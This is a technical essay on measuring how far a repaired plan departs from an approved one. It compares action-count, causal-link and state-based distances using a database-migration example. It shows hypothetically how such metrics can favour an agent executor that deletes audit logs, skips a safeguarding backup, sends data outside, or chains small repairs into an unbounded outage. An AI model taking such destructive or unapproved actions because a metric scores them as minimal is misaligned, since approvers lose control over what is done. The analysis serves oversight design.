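On the database plan, PURGE scores 1 for deleting the logs and 0 for using all six approved steps. OUTSIDE scores 1 for the new backup and 1 for abandoning the old one. SPLIT scores 1 for each half backup and 1 for the abandoned backup. The totals of 1, 2 and 3 match the plain count that includes repeats. Saetti and Scala prove that this holds in general, so any planner that guarantees the plan with the lowest total also guarantees a minimal repair. A faster planner without that guarantee still returns a plan that works, but perhaps not the closest one.

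The rewritten problem is only slightly larger than the original, and on problems from the 2018 planning competition the approach was competitive with LPG-adapt, a specialised repair program that doesn't guarantee a minimal repair. Because Resa uses the plain count, it also ignores the order of actions. One could in principle replace the cost of 1 with the weights discussed above, so that the planner looks for the closest plan by the weighted count.

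Saetti and Scala illustrate a minimal repair with an agent on a grid that has a seven-move plan to fetch a key. The plan takes the agent from square (4,0) left to (3,0), up to (3,2), left to (0,2), and up to (0,3). After the first move, the agent finds a wall in its way.

One route around the wall takes six moves, along the bottom row and up the far side. Only the last is in the old plan. With five new moves and six unused old ones, its distance is 11. Another route takes eight moves. The agent steps back to (4,0), goes up and around the wall to (3,2), and follows the last four moves of the old plan from there. With four new moves and three unused old ones, its distance is 7. No working plan has a smaller distance, so the minimal repair is this longer route, which begins by undoing the only move the agent has made. Both distances count the move already made as unused, because neither route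 repeats it.

Whether the detour is worthwhile depends on how much a changed action burdens the people who rely on the plan. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) models this burden as a fixed penalty for each changed action. The agent starts with the value of the best new plan and subtracts any loss of quality, the computation needed to find the plan, and the total penalty for changes. If both routes need the same computation, the agent should choose the closer one when the penalties it avoids exceed the quality it loses. On the grid, the closer route avoids four changes but takes two extra moves, so it is the better choice if the penalty for a changed action is greater than half a move. However, the model uses the same penalty for every action, so it would undervalue the logs just as the plain count does.

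Eiter, Erdem and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Similar/Diverse Solutions in Answer Set Programming*, use a form of logic programming to find a plan within a chosen distance *k* of a given one. This fits an approval that allows, say, at most two changed actions. If no such plan exists, the executor has to ask. They also mention that a robot that has collided with an obstacle may need a plan far from the old one rather than close to it, so that it doesn't hit the same obstacle again.

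People sometimes defend minimal change as a way to save computing effort. Nebel and Koehler (1993) showed in *Plan Modification versus Plan Generation* that this argument fails in the worst case. Deciding whether a new problem has a plan that keeps at least *k* steps of the old one is at least as hard as deciding whether it has any plan at all, because one can rewrite any planning problem as a repair problem. In general the two are equally hard, and no efficient method is known for either.

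For some restricted kinds of problem, repair is harder than planning from scratch. Nebel and Koehler describe one in which finding a new plan is quick but keeping as many old steps as possible is NP-complete, so no efficient method for it is known. Their proof encodes a logic puzzle in the choice of which steps to drop. The old plan contains two steps for each variable in the puzzle, and the repair has to drop one of them. The choice between them sets the variable to true or false. Finding a repair that drops as few steps as possible then amounts to solving the puzzle.

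The difficulty remains even when the new problem differs from the old one by a single fact in the goals or starting state, such as vault A being full. Finding the largest reusable part of a plan is also as hard as planning itself, so an executor can't quickly work out what to keep and then fill in the rest.

These are worst-case results, and typical repairs can be much faster. Nebel and Koehler cite one system that cut running time by 79% on average by reusing plans for stacking blocks, and another that sometimes ran more slowly with reuse if the old plan wasn't close enough. But the first system used a quick procedure to choose what to keep, and their result implies that such a procedure can't always find the largest reusable part, so its repairs were not necessarily minimal. Tewari argues that if planning from scratch comes to take language-model agents almost no effort, the remaining reason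 to keep an old plan is that other people depend on it.

### How much of a plan survives

Fox and colleagues compared replanning from scratch with a repair method built on the LPG planner. Repair kept the new plan closer to the old one and could be faster. Tewari cites their results on DriverLog-Time, a benchmark about drivers, trucks and packages, where repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the original plan's first step, compared with 66.0% for replanning. Repair's advantage grew with problem size.

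Those experiments covered only changes that occur before execution begins, like the full vault. Goldman and colleagues extended the comparison to plans that break partway through, using more than 700 planning and repair problems in three benchmark domains. They introduced random events that made some later action impossible, such as the loss of a rock sample or a satellite instrument needing recalibration. For both programs, SHOPFixer and an extended version of LPG, repaired plans were closer to the originals than replanned ones by compression distance. The speed results were less uniform. In two of the three domains, repair had no clear advantage for LPG, which solved the problems within a few hundredths of a second whether it repaired or replanned.

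The travel experiments by Yuan and colleagues are more recent and involve language models. Their 500 single-disruption cases each make one flight, hotel or attraction unavailable, and 375 of them have a solution. Another 200 cases, all solvable, combine two or three disruptions. The study tested three programs:

- LLM–Z3 plans from scratch. A language model extracts the traveller's requirements, and a solver looks for an itinerary that meets them.
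- IPyHOPPER repairs the itinerary as a tree of tasks. It replaces a part that contains the failed booking and moves up the tree if that doesn't work. It uses no language model.
- The iTIMO adapter has a language model add, replace or delete items in the existing itinerary.

The results below are for the versions of LLM–Z3 and iTIMO that used Gemini 3.8 Flash. A slot is one commitment in the accepted itinerary, such as the hotel in a given city.

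| Program | Solvable cases repaired, one disruption | Edits | Slots kept | Cases repaired, several disruptions | Edits | Slots kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM–Z3 | 96.0% | 6.6 | 65.4% | 93.0% | 9.1 | 57.3% |
| IPyHOPPER | 95.7% | 1.0 | 92.7% | 89.0% | 2.2 | 86.7% |
| iTIMO adapter | 83.7% | 1.0 | 92.6% | 67.0% | 2.1 | 86.2% |

After a single disruption, replanning changed about a third of what the traveller had accepted, while both kinds of repair changed less than a tenth. The averages cover only successful repairs, so a program could look more stable by failing on the difficult cases. That doesn't explain the gap between LLM–Z3 and IPyHOPPER, because on the 167 cases with several disruptions that both repaired, LLM–Z3 averaged 9.1 edits and IPyHOPPER averaged 2.2.

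Planning from scratch does not necessarily disturb more of the plan. LLM–Z3 was not told to stay close to the accepted itinerary, and it checked up to 25 combinations of flights, hotels and attractions without considering how similar they were to the old ones. The figures show the results of replanning without a stability requirement. Resa also gives the whole problem to a planner, but it sets costs that make the planner look for the closest plan. It finds a minimum, which neither IPyHOPPER nor the iTIMO adapter can guarantee.

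Staying close to the original plan may also make some cases harder to solve. When a flight, a hotel and an attraction all became unavailable, the iTIMO adapter with Gemini repaired 19 of 50 itineraries and LLM–Z3 repaired 46. The programs also had different time limits and numbers of attempts, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from editing locally.

### Counting commitments instead of text

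Yuan and colleagues count changed bookings rather than changes to the text, because a text comparison would count a reworded description of the same hotel as a change and would treat a switch to a different hotel with a similar name as a tiny one. Their program looks up each commitment by a fixed label, which is the route for flights, the city for hotels and rental cars, and the day for sets of attractions. If the hotel listed for a city is the same before and after the repair, the slot counts as unchanged, even if the itinerary describes the hotel differently.

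This works because travel plans have a regular structure. The labels also determine how finely the plan is divided, so the executor can't lower its score by merging two bookings into one line. One of the two scores, the share of slots kept, misses additions because it covers only what was in the original itinerary. With the six steps of the database plan as slots, PURGE would keep 100%.

A plan that an LLM agent writes in ordinary language has no such labels, so a person or a program has to decide which steps in the two plans are the same before anyone can count missing and added steps. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) shows how uncertain this matching can be. It compares two plans for each of 104 tasks on live websites. One came from experts' notes on the essential steps, which a language model turned into sentences and the researchers then corrected. A language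 model produced the other on its own.

The experts' plans averaged 3.0 steps, and those of the model GPT-5 nano averaged 5.5. Of the experts' steps, 60.6% matched exactly one step in the model's plan, 29.5% corresponded to several finer steps, 5.7% matched only in part, and 4.2% were absent. Of the model's steps, 29.4% matched nothing in the experts' plan.

These were independent plans for the same task, not a plan and its repair, so the figures don't directly measure how much a repair changes. They show how often two descriptions of the same job divide it into different steps. Suppose an executor rewrites the database plan and describes two of the six steps as two finer steps each. An exact comparison counts two missing steps and four added ones, a distance of 6. That is twice the distance of SPLIT, although the executor would do exactly what the approver accepted.

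A more lenient comparison has the opposite problem. If it counts several finer steps as equivalent to one approved step, it may match SPLIT's two half backups to "Back up to vault A" and give SPLIT a distance close to 0. The approver would then not learn that restoring the database now requires two vaults.

In the website study, a language model, GPT-5 nano, also did the matching. Aghzal and colleagues checked samples of its other judgements by hand, and agreed with it in 41 of 50 cases on whether a step had succeeded and in 43 of 50 on whether a whole task had. Those figures don't measure how accurately it matched steps between plans. GPT-5 nano is a small model from 2025, and current models may well match steps more accurately, but they would still need a rule for when a more detailed description counts as a change.

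Formal plans reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. When the same model wrote its steps in the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation for actions with preconditions and effects, exact matches rose to 67.7%. The share of experts' steps that it split fell to 22.7%, and the share of its own steps that matched nothing fell to 15.4%.

An executor can avoid much of this error if each approved step has a number. It can then list the numbers of the steps it keeps and write text only for the new ones. An ordinary program can compute any of the distances in this section from that list without interpreting sentences. The numbers have to refer to specific operations, because OUTSIDE would score 0 if they referred to the lines of a summary.

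## Comparing the reasons behind the steps

An approver who wants a backup in case the switch goes wrong cares about what the step is for, which a count of changed actions ignores. Causal-link distance tries to take it into account by comparing the links between steps. If *L*(*X*) is the set of causal links in plan *X*, the distance is

*D*(*P*, *R*) = 1 − |*L*(*P*) ∩ *L*(*R*)| / |*L*(*P*) ∪ *L*(*R*)|

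The fraction is the number of links that both plans contain, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Nguyen and colleagues define it alongside the Jaccard distance for actions, which has the same form. The approved database plan has nine links:

| Link | Supplier | Fact | Needed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | space in vault A | Back up to vault A |
| 2 | Start | service running | Stop the service |
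| 3 | Stop the service | service stopped | Copy the data |
| 4 | Copy the data | data on new server | Test the copy |
| 5 | Back up to vault A | backup exists | Switch traffic |
| 6 | Test the copy | copy tested | Switch traffic |
| 7 | Switch traffic | traffic on new server | Restart the service |
| 8 | Switch traffic | traffic on new server | Goal |
| 9 | Restart the service | service running | Goal |

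The full vault breaks link 1. To list the links of the three repairs, we need all their preconditions, including three that the example has so far assumed. Deleting the logs requires permission, and the two half backups require space in vault B and vault C. All three hold at the start, so each adds one link from the starting state.

PURGE keeps links 2 to 9. The deletion now supplies the space in vault A, so a new link replaces link 1. The deletion's precondition adds another link, so three of the eleven links differ. OUTSIDE loses links 1 and 5 and adds two, one for the account and one for the new backup. SPLIT loses the same two links and adds four.

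| Repair | Links lost | Links added | Distance | Distance if any supplier will do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PURGE | 1 | 2 | 3/11 = 0.273 | 0.100 |
| OUTSIDE | 2 | 2 | 4/11 = 0.364 | 0.200 |
| SPLIT | 2 | 4 | 6/13 = 0.462 | 0.333 |

The last column is for an approver who doesn't mind which action supplies a fact. It compares only the fact and the step that needs it. Link 5 therefore counts as kept under OUTSIDE and SPLIT, because the switch still has its backup.

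These scores depend on how thoroughly someone has written down the preconditions. Without the three extra preconditions, PURGE would score 2/10, and OUTSIDE and SPLIT would tie at 4/11. Whether the measure favours sending the company's data outside would therefore depend on whether anyone had recorded that a backup needs space. An organisation that uses causal links should settle the preconditions before approval, along with the list of permitted actions.

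### Where links and action counts agree

The ranking is the same as for the action count because changing an action changes every link that the action is part of. PURGE changes one action and three links, OUTSIDE two actions and four links, and SPLIT three actions and six links. Nguyen and colleagues give an example of two three-step plans that differ in one step. The plans share two of their four distinct actions, so their action distance is 0.5. Their link distance is higher, at 0.571, because each plan has two links that involve the step they don't share, which leaves only three of the seven distinct links in common.

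The measure in effect weights each new action by how many facts it needs and supplies, which is a poor guide to how much harm the action does. Destroying the logs adds nothing to PURGE's score because no step needs them. As with the action count, SPLIT is never chosen, even after either approver's record rules out one of the other repairs.

An approver who relied only on having some backup before the switch has no reason to accept this ranking. Every step kept from the approved plan still gets each fact it needs, whichever repair the executor chooses. The scores differ because of what the new steps need, such as an account or space in another vault, which this approver may not care about.

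The two measures can disagree when steps change order. Suppose the approved plan had a seventh step, sending a test order, which needs the service running and achieves a third goal, "test order accepted". If the executor moves this step to the beginning, the plan still works and contains the same seven actions, so its plain action distance is 0. But the test order now relies on the service already running at the start instead of on the restart. One of the eleven links has changed, so the distance based on links is 2/12, or 0.167. The change matters because the order now tests the old server instead of the new one.

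Comparing causal links detects a reordering only if it changes what a step depends on. Moving the backup to just after the service stops leaves all nine links in place, so the distance is 0, even though the service is down for longer. Abdelwahed and colleagues trace causal links to planners that produce partially ordered plans, which fix the order of two steps only if something requires it.

If a plan includes two backups before the switch, either could count as the supplier. Nguyen and colleagues note that a plan may have several valid sets of links, and their program uses whichever set its solver produces. If two programs choose different sets for the same plan, the distance between the plan and itself could come out above 0. A fixed rule, such as always choosing the latest supplier, prevents this.

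To keep the links of repeated actions separate, *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (2024) stores links by their position in the plan. This works within one plan, but comparing two plans by position would treat nearly every link in PURGE as changed, because the deletion moves all the other steps down by one. Giving each step a permanent number avoids this problem.

Some definitions are also too narrow. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) uses the same formula but describes a link as running from an action to "the next action". Taken literally, that would exclude link 5, since three steps separate the backup from the switch.

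### Repairing only the broken links

Causal links can guide a repair as well as score it. Kambhampati and Hendler (1992), in *A validation-structure-based theory of plan modification and reuse*, describe a program called PRIAR that stores a plan together with an explanation of why it works. The explanation, which they call the validation structure, consists of validations. Each validation has four parts:

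- an effect, which is the fact that a step makes true
- a source, which is the step that makes it true
- a condition, which is what a later step or goal requires
- a destination, which is that later step or goal

A causal link contains one fact, while a validation contains both an effect and a condition. The effect and condition can differ, because one fact may guarantee another. For example, the effect "vault A has 500 gigabytes free" satisfies the condition "vault A has at least 200 gigabytes free". If only 300 gigabytes turn out to be free, PRIAR can use the new fact to support the same condition without changing the steps.

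A plan's validation structure can go wrong in three ways. A validation fails if its source no longer provides the effect, or if another step may undo the effect before the destination needs it. A validation is missing if nothing supports a goal or precondition, as when the approver adds a goal partway through. A validation is unnecessary if no chain of validations leads from it to a goal. In Kambhampati and Hendler's theory, a complete plan with none of these faults will work, according to the planner's model of the world.

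For a full vault, PRIAR would proceed as follows:

1. It compares the expected situation with the actual one, and marks "space in vault A" as no longer true.
2. It finds the validations that relied on that fact. Only the one that supports the backup fails, and no other fact can take its place, so PRIAR adds a placeholder task, "achieve space in vault A", before the backup.
3. It passes the unfinished plan to an ordinary planner, which looks for actions to fill the placeholder and prefers those it expects to disturb the existing validations least.

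Deleting the logs fills the placeholder and disturbs nothing, so the result is PURGE. PRIAR would reach a different result if the model classified "space in vault A" as a filter condition, which the planner may check but may not try to bring about. When a filter condition fails, PRIAR undoes the decision that introduced it, here the decision to use vault A, and looks for another way to make the backup. That leads to OUTSIDE or SPLIT. Whether the logs are at risk therefore depends on how the person writing the model classifies this one condition.

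PRIAR keeps a step if any of its effects is still useful. Kambhampati and Hendler illustrate a drawback of this rule with a traveller who plans to catch a flight and buy a newspaper at the airport. If the traveller no longer needs to fly, PRIAR keeps the trip to the airport because it still provides the newspaper. The repaired plan is close to the original, but few travellers would want to go to the airport just for a newspaper.

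PRIAR can also remove too many steps. Suppose someone deletes the rule that switching traffic requires a tested copy. PRIAR then removes the test because it no longer serves a purpose. In the model, only the test requires the data on the new server, so PRIAR also removes the copying step and the step that stops the service for copying. The remaining plan backs up the database, switches traffic to an empty server and restarts the service. It still achieves both goals because nobody specified that the new server needs the data.

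Kambhampati and Hendler developed PRIAR mainly to save planning time. Nebel and Koehler cited its average saving of 79% on block-stacking problems. In one test, a twelve-block problem took 1,759 seconds from scratch and 77 seconds when PRIAR started from a three-block plan. Like many repair programs, PRIAR does not guarantee the smallest possible distance.

The same structure helps an executor decide which changes in the world to ignore. Before each step, it needs to check only the facts that the remaining steps and goals rely on. If vault A fills up after the backup finishes, the executor can carry on, because nothing later in the plan needs the space. It would also carry on, for the same reason, if somebody deleted the old logs, even if the audit approver would want to know at once.

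### Keeping the breakdown of tasks

PRIAR works on hierarchical plans, in which a library of methods lists the permitted ways to break down each task. If the top task is to move the database, one subtask might be to make a backup. The library might have three methods for that subtask: use vault A, use the outside company's vault, or split the backup between vaults B and C. When the first method fails, a hierarchical repair program can try another and leave the rest of the breakdown unchanged.

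OUTSIDE and SPLIT both fit this pattern, and each replaces a single branch of the task tree. PURGE is available only if someone has written a method that deletes old logs before a backup. A carefully written library can therefore exclude destructive repairs, though it also excludes good repairs that nobody foresaw.

*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*, by Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, shows that three recent hierarchical programs solve three differently defined repair problems.

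| Program | What it keeps | What the new plan must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| REWRITE | The actions already carried out, as the start of the new plan | The library could have produced the whole plan, including those actions |
| SHOPFIXER | As much of the task tree as it can | The preconditions of the remaining actions and of the methods that produced them |
| IPyHOPPER | As much of the task tree as it can | The preconditions of the remaining actions only |

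IPyHOPPER can in principle find every repair that SHOPFIXER can, because it checks fewer conditions. REWRITE can find some repairs that neither of the others can, and it rejects some that they accept. It also places no limit on how much the remaining steps change. In the database example, no action has been carried out yet, so REWRITE would accept any plan that the library allows, as if it were planning from scratch.

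*A Comparative Analysis of Plan Repair in HTN Planning* (Goldman, Zaidins and colleagues) illustrates the difference with a traveller who takes a bus to a railway station and finds it closed. SHOPFIXER and IPyHOPPER let the traveller take another bus to the airport and fly. REWRITE finds no repair, because the library has one method for rail and another for air, and neither includes bus trips to both the station and the airport.

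This strictness can be useful. In another example, a driver passes through several toll sections and then pays once for each. Only the task breakdown keeps the number of payments equal to the number of sections, so a program that allows extra actions could return a plan with the wrong number of payments. An organisation whose library encodes rules like this has good reason to prefer REWRITE's definition. The looser definitions suit cases where the exact sequence matters less.

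The choice of definition affects how often a program reports that no repair exists. Zaidins and colleagues tested REWRITE, SHOPFIXER and IPyHOPPER on 1,000 repair problems about planetary rovers. REWRITE failed on 99, and in all but two of those it proved that no repair met its definition. SHOPFIXER failed on 35, three of them because it ran out of time. IPyHOPPER has the most permissive definition but failed on 97, 78 of them because it ran out of time. An executor that reports a failure to its approver should therefore say which definition it used and whether it finished searching.

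### How much of the plan needs checking again

Links also show how far a problem can spread. Tewari defines the validation footprint of a broken action as that action plus every action that depends on it, directly or indirectly. In the database plan, the switch depends on the backup and the restart depends on the switch, so the footprint of a broken backup is these 3 of the 6 steps. The other three steps, stopping the service, copying the data and testing the copy, don't depend on the backup.

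If *r*(*a*) other actions depend on action *a*, the footprint of *a* contains 1 + *r*(*a*) actions, so the average footprint is 1 plus the average of *r*(*a*).

| Broken action | Actions that depend on it | *r*(*a*) | Footprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back up | Switch, restart | 2 | 3 |
| Stop | Copy, test, switch, restart | 4 | 5 |
| Copy | Test, switch, restart | 3 | 4 |
| Test | Switch, restart | 2 | 3 |
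| Switch | Restart | 1 | 2 |
| Restart | None | 0 | 1 |

If each of the *n* actions is equally likely to break, the average footprint is the sum of 1 + *r*(*a*) over all actions, divided by *n*. The ones add up to *n*. The *r*(*a*) add up to *R*, the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other. The average is therefore

(*n* + *R*) / *n* = 1 + *R*/*n*

For the database plan, *R* is 12 and *n* is 6, so the average is 1 + 12/6 = 3. The lowest possible average is 1, when no action depends on any other. The highest is (*n* + 1)/2, when each action depends on all the earlier ones. For six steps, that is 3.5, so the database plan is close to the maximum.

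The way a plan's steps depend on one another matters more as the plan gets longer. A sixty-step plan in which every step depends on the one before has an average footprint of 30.5. If the sixty steps instead form four independent chains of fifteen, the average is 8. An organisation that expects to repair its plans can therefore reduce later checking by asking for plans with fewer dependencies.

Tewari treats the footprint as a worst case. If another action can supply the same effect as the broken one, the steps that depend on it can stay as they are. The database repairs all meet this condition because they provide a backup before the switch. Someone may still need to check the later steps, because after SPLIT, recovering from a failed switch requires two vaults.

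The repairs can be ranked by the footprint of their new actions, but not by that of the broken backup, which is the same whichever repair the executor chooses. PURGE's deletion affects four steps: itself, the backup, the switch and the restart. OUTSIDE's new backup affects three, and SPLIT's two half backups together affect four. OUTSIDE therefore leaves the fewest steps to recheck, though PURGE has the smallest causal-link distance.

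### When the model leaves out a reason

The argument for using causal links is that they record why each step is in the plan, but they include only the reasons that someone has put into the model as preconditions or goals. In the database model, switching traffic requires a backup, though the switching software would probably run without one. The company wants the backup so that it can recover if something goes wrong. An engineer who lists only what the software requires could easily leave that precondition out.

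Without it, link 5 disappears and the approved plan has eight links. Nothing in the model now requires the backup, so a fourth repair can skip it and carry out the other five steps. This repair loses only the link between the space in vault A and the backup, and adds none. Its distance is 1/8, or 0.125, against 0.222 for OUTSIDE, 0.300 for PURGE and 0.364 for SPLIT, so the minimal repair is now the one that removes the safeguard. The action count does only slightly better, since it ties skipping the backup with PURGE at a distance of 1.

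Existing repair programs can make the same mistake. *Repairing Plans On-the-fly* (Drabble, Dalton and Tate) describes how the planning system O-Plan responds when an action doesn't have its expected effect. O-Plan checks whether any later step needs the missing effect, and if none does, it ignores the failure. If the backup ran but produced an unusable file, and the model didn't include the need for a backup, O-Plan would go on to switch the traffic.

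Kambhampati and Hendler acknowledge that PRIAR can't correct failures that come from gaps in the planner's model, and that a repair may have to satisfy people or programs outside the planner. In their work on manufacturing, specialist programs make their own commitments based on the plan, and the planner has to track the constraints these commitments imply. A plan whose own links all hold can still break something that a specialist was relying on.

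One reply is to record the decisions behind a plan as well as its causal links. Polyak and Tate (1998), in *Rationale in planning*, divide the reasons behind a plan into causality, dependencies and decisions. Causality covers which step supplies what. Dependencies include which parts of the plan followed from which choice. Decisions cover the options people considered and why they chose one. Of the three, planning researchers had paid the least attention to decisions.

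A record of dependencies lets a program undo a choice without discarding unrelated work. Polyak and Tate describe an early planner for a robot that has to push two boxes together and finds a door locked. The planner looks up the decision that led to the route through that door, removes the steps that followed from it, and plans a route through another room. A similar record for the database plan would show that only step 1 followed from the decision to use vault A.

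Decisions need a fuller record, and Polyak and Tate suggest listing the questions, options and criteria behind them, a format borrowed from design work. One question for the database plan is whether to make a backup. The options are yes and no, and the criterion for yes is that the company must be able to recover from a failed switch. Another question is where to put the backup, with criteria such as who holds the data and how many vaults a recovery needs. An executor with this record could see that skipping the backup reverses a deliberate choice.

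People seem to share this kind of information naturally when they plan together. Polyak and Tate cite a study in which pairs of people made plans over a microphone. The pairs discussed goals, pointed out relevant facts and raised problems with each other's suggestions, and none simply listed actions. A plan that contains only the agreed actions leaves out most of that conversation.

At least one working system recorded some of the reasoning behind a plan's steps. Optimum-AIV, which the European Space Agency commissioned to plan the assembly and testing of spacecraft, recorded users' choices between alternatives. Drabble and colleagues report that during a repair the system could use this record to identify alternative activities, constraints the user might relax, and work that could be done early. It helped the user repair the plan instead of repairing it automatically. The team that built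 equipment bays for the Ariane IV rocket used Optimum-AIV for production planning, so recording choices was practical in at least one demanding setting.

To protect a recorded reason, the executor has to make it a condition that every repair must meet, for instance by making "backup exists" a goal. A plan without a backup then fails, however small its distance. Merely adding the reason to the distance doesn't protect it. Suppose the model still lacks the rule that switching needs a backup, but the executor adds a ninth link from the backup to the approver's recorded reason. Skipping the backup now loses two of the nine links and scores 0.222, while PURGE scores 0.273, so skipping the backup is still the minimal repair.

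Both approvers' records already include the entry required for this, which is that the switch needs a backup. The logs need a separate condition because they are not the reason for any step. If the audit approver records "logs kept" as a goal, PURGE is no longer a working repair. If nobody does, no causal link in the approved plan involves the logs, and PURGE still has the smallest distance of the three.

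## Comparing the states a plan passes through

PURGE scores well on changed actions and on causal links because neither measure counts the loss of the logs. Trajectory distance counts it because it compares the states that the plans pass through, and "logs kept" is true throughout the approved plan but false in PURGE from the first step on.

*Searching for close alternative plans* (Felner, Stern and colleagues, 2007) describes an agent that receives a plan as a sequence of states or actions, can't follow it, and looks for the closest alternative. One of the paper's test problems was finding a path on a road map. Comparing states is appealing here because the states are places, and a good detour passes through most of the same places as the original route.

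This measure compares plans by the states their actions produce, whatever the actions are called. *Domain Independent Approaches for Finding Diverse Plans* (Srivastava, Nguyen and colleagues, 2007) describes two three-step plans that share only their first action but produce the same state after every step, so they count as identical. A third plan has the same actions as one of these two but runs them all at once, so it has no intermediate states and counts as different.

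### Comparing position by position

Nguyen and colleagues give a formula for this comparison. The difference between two states *s* and *t* is the Jaccard distance again, applied to the facts true in each:

*d*(*s*, *t*) = 1 − |*s* ∩ *t*| / |*s* ∪ *t*|

The distance between two plans averages these differences over the states after step 1, after step 2, and so on. If the longer plan has *n* steps and the shorter has *m*, the distance is

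*D*(*P*, *R*) = (1/*n*) × [*d*(*s*₁, *t*₁) + … + *d*(*s*ₘ, *t*ₘ) + (*n* − *m*)]

The last term adds the maximum of 1 for each step of the longer plan that has no counterpart in the shorter one. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) uses the same formula to compare a robot's plan with the plan a person expects.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the measure with three plans for the same two goals. The first and third plans share no actions, so their action distance is 1, the highest possible. Their state distance is lower, at 13/18 (0.722), because some of the same facts become true along the way.

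The comparison for the database plan uses the six facts chosen at the start. The table compares SPLIT with the approved plan as it would have run if vault A had had room. The labels "data" and "traffic" mean that the data and the traffic, respectively, are on the new server.

| After step | True in the approved plan | True in SPLIT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | logs, running, backup | logs, running | 1/3 |
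| 2 | logs, backup | logs, running, backup | 1/3 |
| 3 | logs, backup, data | logs, backup | 1/3 |
| 4 | logs, backup, data | logs, backup, data | 0 |
| 5 | logs, backup, data, traffic | logs, backup, data | 1/4 |
| 6 | logs, backup, data, traffic, running | logs, backup, data, traffic | 1/5 |
| 7 | – | logs, backup, data, traffic, running | 1 |

The differences add up to 2.45, and dividing by seven steps gives 0.350. OUTSIDE has the same number of steps as the approved plan and adds one fact, the outside company's copy, to every state. Its differences are 1/4, 1/3, 1/4, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, which average 0.242. PURGE, which is both late and missing the logs, averages 0.605.

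PURGE now ranks last, as the audit approver would want. But SPLIT ranks behind OUTSIDE because its extra backup step pushes everything after it one position later, and the formula treats that delay as a series of differences. This is a poor reason to rank SPLIT lower, since every state in it also occurs in the approved plan, in the same order.

Nguyen and colleagues also give a version that assumes the shorter plan stays in its last state. SPLIT ends in the same state as the approved plan, so the seventh step then adds nothing to the distance and SPLIT's score falls to 0.207. PURGE falls to 0.490 and OUTSIDE stays at 0.242, which makes SPLIT the minimal repair. Whether a copy of the company's data goes to an outsider would therefore depend on the convention for scoring one leftover step.

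### Letting one state match several

*TRACER* (2026), a paper on simulating users in conversations, notes that matching sequences position by position can overstate their differences. It instead uses dynamic time warping, which Herrmann and Webb (2021), in *Amercing*, trace to speech recognition. Two people can say the same word at different speeds, so the method stretches one recording or the other until similar parts line up. *SAT-RTS* (2026) applies the method to sequences of battlefield states in strategy games.

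For plans, the method matches the first states with each other and the last states with each other. In between, it may match one state to several in the other plan, but it can't skip a state or go backwards. Among all the matchings that obey these rules, it finds the one with the lowest total difference. If *C*(*i*, *j*) is the lowest total for the first *i* states of one plan and the first *j* of the other, then

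*C*(*i*, *j*) = *d*(*s*ᵢ, *t*ⱼ) + min{*C*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1), *C*(*i* − 1, *j*), *C*(*i*, *j* − 1)}

A program fills in a table of these values, and the last cell holds the distance. The table comparing SPLIT with the approved plan has 56 cells, eight states by seven, because the starting state now counts too.

SPLIT's total is 0 only because the comparison includes the starting state. Saving the first half of the backup changes none of the six facts, so the approved plan's starting state can match both SPLIT's starting state and the state after its first step. The remaining states match one to one. Without the starting state, the state after SPLIT's first step would have to be matched with the approved plan's completed backup, which would add 1/3 to the total.

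Stretching doesn't lower OUTSIDE's total, because each of its states after the start includes a fact that is never true in the approved plan. The total stays at 1.45, the sum of the six differences above. For PURGE, matching the state after the deletion to the approved starting state adds 1/2, and the later states each lack the logs, which brings the total to 2.45.

| Repair | Changed actions | State distance by position | State distance after alignment |
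|---|---|---|---|
| PURGE | 1 | 0.605 | 2.45 |
| OUTSIDE | 2 | 0.242 | 1.45 |
| SPLIT | 3 | 0.350 | 0 |

Alignment ranks the repairs in exactly the reverse order of the action count. It is also much harder to influence by rewording the plan. Splitting OUTSIDE's backup into three steps doubled its action count but left its aligned distance at 1.45, because the extra steps change none of the tracked facts. The aligned scores are totals, so they are better for comparing repairs of one plan than for comparing across plans of different lengths.

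### Charging for delay

The drawback is that delay adds nothing to the distance. Suppose a repair copies the database in ten batches while the service is stopped. The nine extra states match the one state in the approved plan where the service is stopped and the data not yet copied, so the distance is 0, even if customers wait all night. *The Dynamic Time Warping as a Means to Assess Solar Wind Time Series* (2021) describes this matching of one point to a long stretch as the method's weak point. But SPLIT needs such a match, and the paper finds that the best alignment of solar wind data needs them too.

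Allowing stretching without penalty also breaks the triangle inequality. *Soft-MSM* (2026) points out that dynamic time warping is not a metric. Suppose the states record only whether the service is running, and the approved plan never stops it. A repair with one step of downtime is at distance 1 from the approved plan. A further repair that extends the downtime to three steps is at distance 0 from the first repair, but at distance 3 from the approved plan. An executor that measured each repair from the previous one could therefore extend an outage indefinitely, with each extension measured as distance 0.

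One remedy is a window that limits how far apart two matched positions can be. *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025) uses one in robot control. With a window of one position, SPLIT still scores 0 and the ten-batch copy has no permitted alignment. Herrmann and Webb object that a window allows complete freedom inside it and none beyond, so they instead add a fixed penalty for each stretch. In their example, two series are the same except that a dip comes one position later in the second. Ordinary warping gives a distance of 0. With a penalty of *ω*, the distance is 2*ω*, because one stretch lines up the dips and another brings the ends back together.

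SPLIT has one more state than the approved plan and needs a single stretch, so it would score *ω*. OUTSIDE would stay at 1.45, PURGE would score 2.45 + *ω*, and the ten-batch copy would score 9*ω*. SPLIT is still the smallest of the three repairs if *ω* is below 1.45. Herrmann and Webb recommend setting *ω* from expert knowledge where possible, which for a plan repair means asking the approver how bad it is to be a step late.

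### Which facts to track

SPLIT scores 0 partly because the list of tracked facts omits its main disadvantage. If the list included "restoring needs two vaults", which becomes true when the second half backup finishes, SPLIT would have one extra fact in every later state, as OUTSIDE does, and its aligned distance would be 1.45. The two repairs would then tie, although SPLIT makes a restoration clumsier and OUTSIDE hands over the company's data. Tracking "first half saved", which few approvers would care about, would raise SPLIT to 1.78 and make OUTSIDE the minimal repair.

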